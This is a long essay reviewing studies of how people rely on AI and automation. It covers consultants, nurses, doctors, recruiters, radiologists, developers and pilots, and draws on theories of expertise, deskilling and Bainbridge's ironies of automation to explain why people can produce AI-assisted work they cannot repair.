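Overall, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so roughly 84% of the GPT-4 users should have been able to solve the case alone. HBS AI Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) attributes the gap to over-reliance on the AI rather than ignorance of the task. That is the most likely explanation, especially since the GPT-4 users also spent less time on the case. But nobody prompted them to check their answers, so it is unclear how many would have corrected their mistakes if asked to.

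Training in prompting did not help and may have made matters worse, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

The coherence scores came from graders who did not know the right answer. They rated the GPT-4 users' recommendations as clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong. A manager who read only the finished recommendation would have had little chance of noticing the error either.

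Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the results of a study of nurses. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested an early-warning tool that predicts which intensive-care patients are about to need emergency attention. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten historical cases and rate their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. In some cases the participants had no AI, and in others they saw its prediction, its notes on the patient's vital signs, or both.

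The researchers scored people on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Compared with working without AI, participants scored 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. At 100% worse, the ratings would not separate the two groups at all. Beyond that, participants would be more worried about the patients who were not in danger than about the emergencies.

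Without AI, the nurses had easily handled some of the cases the tool got wrong, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers also rule out lack of effort. They believe the predictions changed how nurses thought about the patients.

A person who knows enough and makes an effort may still miss an AI's error, because the wrong suggestion can affect how they read the evidence. For example, a nurse who has just seen "low risk" on the screen may put a slowly rising heart rate down to anxiety. Asking her to check again might not help much, because she would still have the suggestion in mind.

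### Warning doctors about bad advice

AI errors can also mislead doctors, including those trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. NEJM Clinician reports that they worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group's suggestions had no errors, while the researchers had inserted serious errors into the other group's. About 70% of the participants consulted the suggestions, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

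A later trial comes closer to Ginac's test. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light signal and an accuracy score for each piece of advice. Three language models from different families supplied the scores.

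The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). At least some of them evidently had knowledge that they did not use until the warning appeared. However, a traffic light that changes from case to case also shows physicians which advice to suspect, so they have less to notice for themselves. A third group told only to check every case would have shown how much a reminder achieves by itself. The warnings also depend on the other models not making the same mistake.

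Doctors may copy less from an AI in real clinics. The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether doctors notice the chatbot's errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed, and this comparison did not separate good advice from bad.

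### Rejecting advice that was right

Noticing when an AI is wrong means being able to tell its correct advice from its wrong advice. Someone who rejects every suggestion will never accept an error, but will also lose all the good advice. In one experiment, recruiters were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to deserve an interview. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's skills, so every decision had a correct answer. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had a perfect AI, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "bad" one that was right about 75% of the time. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and could practise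 with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

Recruiters with the bad AI spent more time on each application and opened more of the applicant's details than those with the good AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that people with a better AI are tempted to stop paying attention and can make worse decisions as a result.

There is little evidence that recruiters made worse decisions with the good AI than with the bad one. According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, the paper's results imply that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the bad AI and 74.4% with the good one. The one-point difference between the two AIs could easily be chance. It is statistically significant only on a second measure, which also accounts for recruiters' confidence in each decision. Collins doubts that this result would replicate, but has more faith in the differences in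 time and effort.

By his figures, the good AI alone would be right on about 85 of 100 applications, but recruiters who used it were right on only about 74. Even if they corrected none of its errors, they must have overruled about 11 correct recommendations. If they corrected five errors, they must have overruled about 16. With the bad AI, recruiters corrected roughly as many errors as they overruled correct recommendations.

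The recruiters with the good AI would have done better if they had followed it every time. They may have looked less closely than those with the bad AI, but their larger problem was that they could not tell which recommendations to reject. Mathematical ability is hard to judge from a CV, so their mistakes probably came more from a lack of knowledge than from carelessness.

### Does experience protect people?

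Experience sometimes helps people notice when the AI is wrong, but rarely enough to rely on. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

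| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still erred more than half the time. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so part of each drop in accuracy may come from losing useful help.

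*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews research which found that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with an AI's errors more often, and that people in general defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check. The second finding matters for programmers because checking a large program can take almost as much knowledge as writing it.

Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the bad AI but worse with the good and perfect ones, since they were more inclined to trust their own judgement, apparently because experience had made them more confident. Overruling the AI helps only when it is wrong often enough.

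AI Frontiers reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but the study included only a dozen licensed nurses, too few to settle the question. The consultants at Boston Consulting Group were all early in their careers. Those with shorter tenure were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve the difficult case, but that figure combines people with and without GPT-4, so it does not show that tenure protected anyone from bad advice.

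The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians resisted an AI's wrong explanations better than laypeople did, but deferred to the AI noticeably more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Experienced people who ask the AI first may therefore lose some of the advantage of their experience.

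### Misjudging one's own performance

People can badly misjudge how well they are doing with AI, so they may see less reason to check its work. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although the data are consistent with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them 20% faster.

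The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published estimates in February 2026. Ten developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure.

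The gap between belief and measurement remains a useful warning. METR still treats developers' own estimates as unreliable, and in a May 2026 survey of AI use, it said the most severe problem with surveys is that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions.

One reason is that a developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI does not find out how long it would have taken without it. Similarly, someone who always has AI available seldom finds out whether they could repair their work alone. Ginac cites METR's first result to argue that engineers do not reliably see the gap in their own understanding, but concedes that the result concerns their judgement of speed, not their knowledge of a system.

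There is a little evidence on whether people notice when they understand AI-assisted work less well. Oertel and colleagues' participants took longer to find errors in code they had produced with a chatbot, but only about a third rated their understanding of it lower.

### When few reported failures is a bad sign

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, a study of chat logs by Potts and Sudhof (2026), skilled users seemed to fail more often than novices. This could be because skilled users noticed more errors and therefore reported more of them. The logs came from people who got free use of ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025 in return for sharing their conversations. Language models rated about 27,000 of these conversations for the user's skill with AI, the difficulty of the task and any signs of failure. The main analysis covers about 21,000, after Potts and Sudhof removed two large batches of unusual conversations.

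They call a failure invisible if the conversation seems to end well but the user didn't get what they needed. For example, the user may accept a false statement without challenging it, or receive a plausible answer to a slightly different question. The table converts their percentages into failures per 100 conversations.

| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24 | 64 |
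| Failure at least partly visible | 3 | 50 |
| Failure wholly invisible | 21 | 14 |

Novices had more wholly invisible failures, although their tasks were much easier (averaging 1.5 out of 5 for difficulty, compared with 3.1 for the most skilled users). Skilled users questioned the answers and asked for corrections, and their conversations were more likely to include a partial recovery. After accounting for difficulty and conversation length, Potts and Sudhof found that more skilled users were more successful. A company that counted only complaints would wrongly conclude that the AI works far better for novices.

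Part of this pattern follows from how skill was defined. The rating model counted pushing back and refining an answer as signs of skill, and the same behaviour makes failures visible. The ratings also measure skill with AI, not knowledge of the subject, and they describe single conversations rather than people. The recoveries do not show that skilled users could have repaired anything alone, since they still had the AI. The newest model in the logs was GPT-4.1 mini, so current models presumably produce fewer of the simpler failures.

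Surveys of programmers have a similar limitation. The developers whom Latif and colleagues surveyed could report the bugs they had accepted only if someone had since found them.

A manager can estimate how many errors a team misses by planting known ones. Imagine two accounting teams that each check a set of AI-written reports containing 20 real errors. The first team reports 15 errors and the second reports 3, so the second seems to have the more reliable AI. The manager then adds 20 known errors to each team's reports. The first team finds 15 of them, or 75%, and the second finds 3, or 15%. Dividing the number of real errors each team reported by its detection rate gives an estimate of 20 real errors for both (15 ÷ 0.75 and 3 ÷ 0.15). The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the manager plants obvious mistakes, both teams will look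 more vigilant than they are, and the estimate will be too low.

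## Why can people produce work they cannot repair?

Repairing a piece of work takes different knowledge from producing it. An AI can supply the knowledge needed for production, so a person can produce work without learning how to repair it. Decades before language models, psychologists described a milder form of this problem in people who did a job well without knowing why their methods worked.

### Routine and adaptive experts

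*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) calls such people routine experts. They work quickly and accurately as long as conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can change them when conditions change. For example, an amateur gardener might grow African violets for years in a greenhouse that controls its own temperature and humidity, without learning what the plants need or what is in the fertiliser. If the greenhouse's heating broke, the gardener would have little idea what to do. A rice farmer has to cope with odd weather and plant disease, and so probably learns how the plants respond.

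Hatano and Inagaki say that people understand a method if they can explain why it works, or can at least judge whether a variation would work or adapt the method to new constraints. Someone without that understanding can only try things and see what happens. For example, if a clinic's booking page keeps giving two patients the same appointment, a developer might try rearranging the buttons.

But a routine expert can do the ordinary work alone. Hatano and Inagaki describe abacus users who have practised so much that they can calculate in their heads as accurately as with the abacus, and often faster. A fragile expert may have no such skill, so without the AI he may be unable to build even an ordinary booking page, let alone find out what is wrong with one.

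Hatano and Inagaki suggested that people are more likely to become adaptive experts if their materials vary, if little depends on the result, and if those around them value understanding more than speed. In one of their experiments, students who expected their translation of a letter to be evaluated spent longer on it and looked up more words, but did less to bring out what the letter left implicit. A programmer who uses AI to meet a deadline has few of these conditions. The AI handles most of the differences between tasks, mistakes have serious consequences, and the client wants the work quickly. But Hatano and Inagaki admitted that they had little evidence for their suggestions, and their examples came from farming, cooking and arithmetic.

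### How experts see a problem

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The undergraduates, who had just finished a semester of mechanics, grouped the problems by what they described, with blocks on slopes in one pile and rotating objects in another. The doctoral students grouped them by the law of physics needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. They were also slower, taking about 45 seconds per problem on the first sort compared with the undergraduates' 30.

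Software faults also have surface symptoms and underlying causes. A course missing from a timetable and two patients booked into the same appointment look like unrelated problems, but an experienced programmer may recognise both as timing faults. Sankaranarayanan's free users focused on the visible parts of the page, much as the undergraduates focused on slopes.

AI lets people succeed even when they see a problem as a novice would. A physics student who sees only a block on a slope will often choose the wrong equation and get the wrong answer. But a developer using AI can describe only what should appear on the screen and still receive code that handles the timing correctly, so he never finds out that he didn't understand the problem.

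The contrast between experts and novices is less sharp than Chi and colleagues' study suggests. *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* reports that attempts to replicate the study often fail because the result depends heavily on the choice of problems. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, experts relied mainly on underlying principles, but surface similarities still lowered their performance. A misleading symptom can presumably distract an experienced programmer too.

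### Working and practising

People do not necessarily get better at something by doing it for a living. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) uses "deliberate practice" for activities designed specifically to improve performance, with tasks aimed at a weakness, prompt feedback and repetition. At work, people have to deliver good results straight away, so they stick to methods they trust. A baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and perhaps one or two of those test his weakness. In three hours of practice, he can face several hundred pitches. Ericsson later wrote that doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement.

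Programmers who write their own code get some practice at repair because their code keeps breaking, though it isn't deliberate practice. Programmers who use AI may get less of this practice, as Shen and Tamkin's participants did. Ericsson had in mind people who had done the work often enough to stop improving at it, whereas a fragile expert may have hardly begun to practice repair.

Ericsson and colleagues also made the broader claim that differences in practice largely explain who becomes the best, but the evidence for that claim is weaker. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the original study of violin students with 39 violinists, using interviewers who did not know how accomplished each one was. Unlike in the original, accumulated practice did not rise with each level of skill, and its effect was substantial but considerably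 smaller. This dispute is about why some people become better than others. The argument about fragile experts depends only on the claim that a person needs some form of experience to improve, which Macnamara and Maitra call indisputable.

### Talking about work and doing it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) introduced the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk competently about a field without being able to do the work. They call the ability to do it "contributory expertise". A review of their later book in American Scientist describes Collins as the prototype of the interactional expert. Through his long research on gravitational-wave physicists, he learned to discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not run the experiments or do the mathematics.

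A fragile expert contributes a working program but may be unable to discuss how it works. He may have only what Collins and Evans call "beer-mat knowledge". *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their book, gives the example that knowing how a bishop moves does not make someone a chess player. Knowing that `await` makes a program wait is similar.

The distinction is also a reason to be cautious about the Explanation Gate, which tests whether people can talk about code. All 26 gated users needed the judging model's approval for their explanations, yet ten could not repair the fault. Some had gamed the gate, but others may have learned to describe the code without learning to fix it.

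Should a person who directs an AI have to be able to do the work themselves? Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that a new skill is emerging, which they call orchestration expertise. It consists of guiding AI systems, judging their output and taking responsibility for it. One of them watched his eight-year-old daughter make a song in an afternoon with ChatGPT and a music generator. He thinks she learned something, because she had to notice when the lyrics didn't express what she wanted.

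That seems right about songs, because the person who wants the song can hear what is wrong with it. It is less reassuring about a booking page that looks fine while it double-books patients. Rousse and Scapini themselves say that good judgement has historically come from experience in junior jobs and apprenticeships, which AI may be eroding.

### Producing, explaining and failing

One reason using an AI's answer may teach people little is that people remember what they produce better than what they read. In 1978, the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave some people complete word pairs, such as "rapid" and "fast", and gave others the first word and only the first letter of the second. The second group later remembered the words better. Word pairs are much simpler than programs, but this "generation effect" could help explain why so many of Bergh's ChatGPT users could not recall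 a line of the code they had submitted. Diagnosing code also takes more than remembering it.

People also learn more when they explain things to themselves. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. Those who later solved the most problems had explained more of the steps to themselves. They may just have been better students, but a 1994 experiment by Chi and colleagues provides stronger evidence. Schoolchildren who had to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation learned more than those who read it twice.

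In these studies, the learner does the explaining. This could be why asking the AI for an explanation was not associated with better understanding in Balepur and colleagues' experiment.

Failing at a problem can also prepare people to solve later ones. Manu Kapur (2008), who called this "productive failure", had groups of secondary-school students in India work on either messy or well-defined physics problems without help. The groups with messy problems struggled and produced worse solutions, but their members later did better on both kinds of problem. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) summarises research in which people who tried and failed before being taught understood more than people who were taught first. The failed attempts apparently help them recognise which features of the problem matter. People who get an immediate answer from an AI have no time to make such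 attempts.

Yu and Moon interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea. They conclude that senior engineers now use AI for the small bug fixes and routine features that juniors used to struggle with. The interviews record how these 14 people see the change but don't test whether the juniors are worse at repair.

Yu and Moon also draw on the psychologist Robert Bjork's idea of "desirable difficulties", which slow people down at first but help them remember and apply what they learn. If he is right, smooth early progress is often a sign of shallow learning. An AI that removes these difficulties could therefore improve a novice's program but reduce how much the novice learns from working on it.

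### The cognitive load account

Sankaranarayanan explains the founding experiment with cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988. People can hold only a little in mind at a time, and the theory now distinguishes three demands on that capacity. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, such as working out what should happen if the server refuses an enrolment. Extraneous load comes from how the task is set up, such as confusing syntax. Germane load is the effort of turning the material into lasting knowledge.

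Sankaranarayanan argues that when AI handles the logic as well as the syntax, a novice skips the mental effort inherent in the task (intrinsic load) and has nothing from which to build lasting knowledge. The Explanation Gate is meant to restore the effort that goes into learning (germane load) by making the novice work through the logic.

This is plausible but difficult to test, because germane load is hard to measure separately from the learning it should produce. The educational researcher Ton de Jong raised a similar objection to the theory in 2010. The theory could have explained either success or failure at the repair. Most gated users at first found the gate annoying or obstructive, but most of them succeeded at the repair, so Sankaranarayanan says the gate added germane load. If they had failed, a supporter of the theory could have said it added extraneous load.

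Sankaranarayanan inferred the loads from records of how people worked, and concluded that free users' germane load fell effectively to zero. But these users spent some time thinking about code, and six of them repaired the fault. The paper also cites a study of brain activity during essay writing, in which ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Sankaranarayanan calls this a "direct physiological signature" of suppressed germane processing, but people doing less work of any kind might show the same pattern.

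### Programming as theory building

A skilled programmer can still be unable to repair a particular program. Naur (1985) offered an explanation in *Programming as Theory Building*, arguing that the main result of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the real world, why it is written as it is, and how best to make a change. Naur believed that documentation could not fully convey this theory, because the theory includes seeing that a new situation resembles an old one, which can't be reduced to rules.

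In one of his examples, a group of programmers set out to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They had the full code and long discussions of its design, and they could ask the original programmers for advice. Even so, they several times proposed additions that ignored what the design could already do and would have ruined its simplicity. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives that fitted the existing design.

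His other example is a company that sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The company's own fault-finders had worked on the system since its design. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finders could easily clear up.

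Naur considered a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to throw the old code away and solve the problem afresh.

Naur drew these cases from his own experience and that of people he knew, and his phrase "strictly impossible" is too strong. Oertel and colleagues' participants found two-thirds of the planted errors in programs they had never seen, though those programs were tiny. It is easier to accept Naur's more modest claim that people who have built a large system know things about it that help them find its faults, and that others cannot easily learn those things by reading.

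Naur assumed that programmers had a theory of the programs they wrote. If an AI writes a program and nobody works through it, the program is dead by his definition from the day it is delivered. His advice to start again no longer helps. As Ginac points out, an AI can now easily rewrite a program, but rewriting was useful because the programmers built a theory as they did it.

### Missing and outdated theories

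Ginac uses Naur's idea to describe two ways engineers can fail to understand a system. They may never have built a theory of it, which Ginac calls non-construction, or the system may have changed since they built a sound theory of it, which Ginac calls divergence.

In one example of non-construction, an engineer who is new to a system gives an AI the error report and accepts the patch it suggests. When the patch fails, he gives the AI the new error and gets another patch, and he may repeat this dozens of times. He understands each new error no better than the first, because he has never worked out why the program fails. An engineer who spends hours tracing such a fault herself learns how the parts of the system interact and knows why her fix is right.

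Divergence can happen to a veteran. In Ginac's payment example, an experienced engineer's retry code began charging customers twice after six months of AI-written changes. Her check against duplicates relies on a key, an identifier that the service attaches to each payment, and one of the changes moved the step that creates it. If a customer pays $40 and the confirmation gets lost on the way back, the retry code can charge the customer another $40.

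| Step | The system she built | The system after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | The service creates key A and charges $40 | The service creates key A and charges $40 |
| Confirmation is lost | The service does not know that the charge went through | The service does not know that the charge went through |
| Retry | The service sends key A again | The service creates key B and sends that |
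| Her check | Key A is already there, so there is no second charge | Key B is new, so the customer pays another $40 |

Every change had passed the tests and the veteran's own review. She goes straight to her check, because duplicate charges would have come from there in the system she built. Unlike the newcomer, who had no idea where to look, she has a precise idea, but it is out of date.

Ginac concludes that reviewing a change is not the same as working it out oneself. A reviewer can approve code because it looks reasonable. If the engineer had rewritten the retry code herself, she would have had to decide where to create the key, and would probably have remembered that every retry must reuse it.

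The example is invented, and it does not fully separate divergence from carelessness. The engineer knew how the key was supposed to work, so a more careful review might have caught the mistake. A human colleague could also have moved the key and caused the same fault, but the engineer could have asked them what else had changed and why. If an AI wrote the change and she was its only reviewer, she may have nobody to ask.

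Naur thought that newcomers acquire a program's theory by working closely with people who already have it. Ginac worries that this will fail if the veterans no longer work out changes either, but leaves open whether the losses in the two groups make each other worse.

### Testing the explanations

These explanations differ on what a person must do to be able to repair AI-written work. If explaining is enough, people who explain the AI's code should repair it about as well as people who write their own. The gated group's results are consistent with this, but the group was small and the gate may have coached its users. Sankaranarayanan also concedes that the interruption itself might have helped.

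If people have to produce a solution themselves to be able to repair it, reviewing or explaining the AI's code should prepare them less well than writing their own. Two experiments give this some support. Oertel and colleagues' participants found errors faster in their own code, and even the careful reviewers in Balepur and colleagues' experiment understood their code less well than the average student with the limited chatbot. But neither experiment compared explaining with writing, because neither required anyone to explain the AI's code. Typing itself probably doesn't help, since Shen and Tamkin's participants learned no more by retyping the AI's code than by pasting it.

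Kapur's work suggests that the order matters too. People should be better prepared if they try and fail for half an hour before seeing the AI's solution than if they see the solution first and then study it for half an hour. None of the programming experiments described so far compared the two orders.

Ginac predicts that a veteran will diagnose faults in code she worked out herself but not in code that changed without her, even after a reminder to check carefully. Ginac has not tested this, and one observation suggests it is too pessimistic. Two of the developers Latif and colleagues watched had left nearly all the typing to an AI, but they still navigated the code easily because the AI had followed their teams' conventions. A veteran's theory may therefore stay accurate if changes fit a structure she already knows, whereas moving the key broke a rule of that structure.

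A single experiment could test several of these predictions. Three groups of programmers would each spend an hour on the same AI-written booking page. One group would read the code, another would explain it to an examiner, and the third would try to build the page themselves for 45 minutes, then see the code for the last 15. A week later, everyone would try to repair two faults without AI, one in something the examiner had asked about and one in something the examiner had not. If the group that explained the code could repair only the fault in what they had been asked about, they would resemble Hatano and Inagaki's routine experts, who do well until conditions change.

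## What did earlier automation do to skills?

Earlier automation took skill out of some jobs and put it into others. It also left some people in skilled jobs less able to take over when the machine failed, though some skills declined more than others. Airline pilots, for example, mostly kept the ability to fly by hand but struggled to keep track of where they were and work out what had gone wrong.

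### Skill in the job and skill in the person

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, made the classic argument about deskilling in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. Skilled workers have some power over their employer because they know how best to do a job and how long it should take. Managers therefore collect this knowledge in a planning office and send workers detailed instructions. Each remaining step needs little skill, so the firm can hire cheaper workers and replace them easily.

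One of his examples was the machine tool that follows a punched tape. A machinist used to read the drawing, decide how to cut the metal and then cut it. With tape control, a programmer in an office could make the decisions and leave an operator to load the metal and watch.

Critics replied that new machines also create skilled work, since somebody has to design, program and mend them. An occupation can also change without becoming less skilled. The economist James Bessen gives the example of bank tellers, who handled less cash after cash machines arrived and spent more time on customers' other needs. In England, the share of unskilled workers rose from 20% in 1700 to 39% in 1850, but economic historians also find that new skills emerged in that period. Factories hired many women and children who had never learned a trade, so the rise does not mean that craftsmen lost their skills.

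Braverman described jobs that no longer required a skill. A fragile expert's job still requires it, and usually has the title and pay that go with it. If the tape makes the machine cut in the wrong place, the operator can send it back to the programmer, but if a clinic's booking page fails, the clinic will complain to the developer who delivered it without reading the code. The managers Braverman wrote about also kept the knowledge they took from their workers, whereas when an AI writes a program that no one studies, perhaps nobody knows how it works.

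### Bainbridge's ironies

The plant operator described in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the closest precursor of the fragile expert. Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave the operators whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes them worse at both.

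Automation first takes away the operator's practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. He will also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections. His knowledge of the process fades as well, because people most easily recall what they use often.

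Automation leaves the operator with the hard cases. If he has to take over, something is probably already wrong, so he needs more skill than usual at a time when he has less. He also starts without a feel for what the plant is doing, and has no time to get one if he must act at once. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

Monitoring an automated system is hard too, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can signal problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators are also expected to check the computer's decisions, even though the firm installed it because it makes those decisions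 better than they do. A novice reviewing an AI's code is in much the same position.

Bainbridge's most important point for fragile experts is about the next generation of operators. The people watching automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand, and she reported a worry that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Classroom teaching would not fill the gap, because people develop this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing whether it works. Sankaranarayanan's novices resemble those later operators because they took charge of a working system without ever having done the work it replaced.

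She added that the most successful systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice. Operators seem to have valued that practice. At one plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. Others whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring insisted on high pay, as the last sign of a status that the work no longer justified.

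The paper supports its argument with a few studies and anecdotes but does not test whether operators had lost their skills. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that equipment had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Taking over after a failure

Researchers have tested part of Bainbridge's argument under the name of the out-of-the-loop problem. When a system fails, people who were only supervising it may not know what to do, and they tend to respond more slowly than people who were controlling it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing an engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated so well that the crew did not notice, and the jet eventually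 stalled and fell thousands of feet before they regained control.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested people on a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions, did varying amounts of the work. When the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. People who had kept more control understood it better. Endsley and Kiris thought this was mainly because people take in less when they passively receive a decision than when they work it out themselves.

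Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse performance.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
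|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked and hurt when it failed, as it does in Sankaranarayanan's results. But rankings show only the direction of an effect, so a small loss and a disastrous one count the same. The correlation for performance after a breakdown also differed between experiments. It was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's experiment but almost zero in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

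The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing machines that only gathered or analysed information with machines that also chose what to do. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured this. If the result holds, it would be a useful warning for programmers, since an AI that rewrites code chooses the fix for the user instead of only explaining the error message.

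Another experiment suggests that people should keep making the decisions. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. The students removed the most boxes when they chose the moves and the computer only carried them out, and fewer when the computer helped to plan.

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students who had learned the task in the laboratory. They had little time to lose a skill, so their trouble after a breakdown probably came from not knowing the current state of the system. Ginac's veteran engineer is in a similar position, because her payment system changed without her involvement. The experiments are weaker evidence about someone who has not programmed unaided for years.

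Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like this can predict how people perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their parts combine in ways nobody can foresee. A large program is probably more like a power station than like boxes on a screen.

### What pilots kept and lost

Pilots provide better evidence about long use. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

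They could still fly well by hand. All 16 had practised it thoroughly in training, but only two said they at least sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) turned off. On arrival at the airport, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds without either aid and 8% with full automation, a difference that could easily be chance. During an abandoned landing, they missed more speeds with the flight director and automatic throttle on (12 of 32) than with neither (2 of 32).

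The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight management computer. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers recorded. Casner told Inside Science that pilots in this position have to build a picture of where they are (a kind of mental model) and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

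Casner and colleagues also injected three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the system that warns pilots of them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind | 100% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
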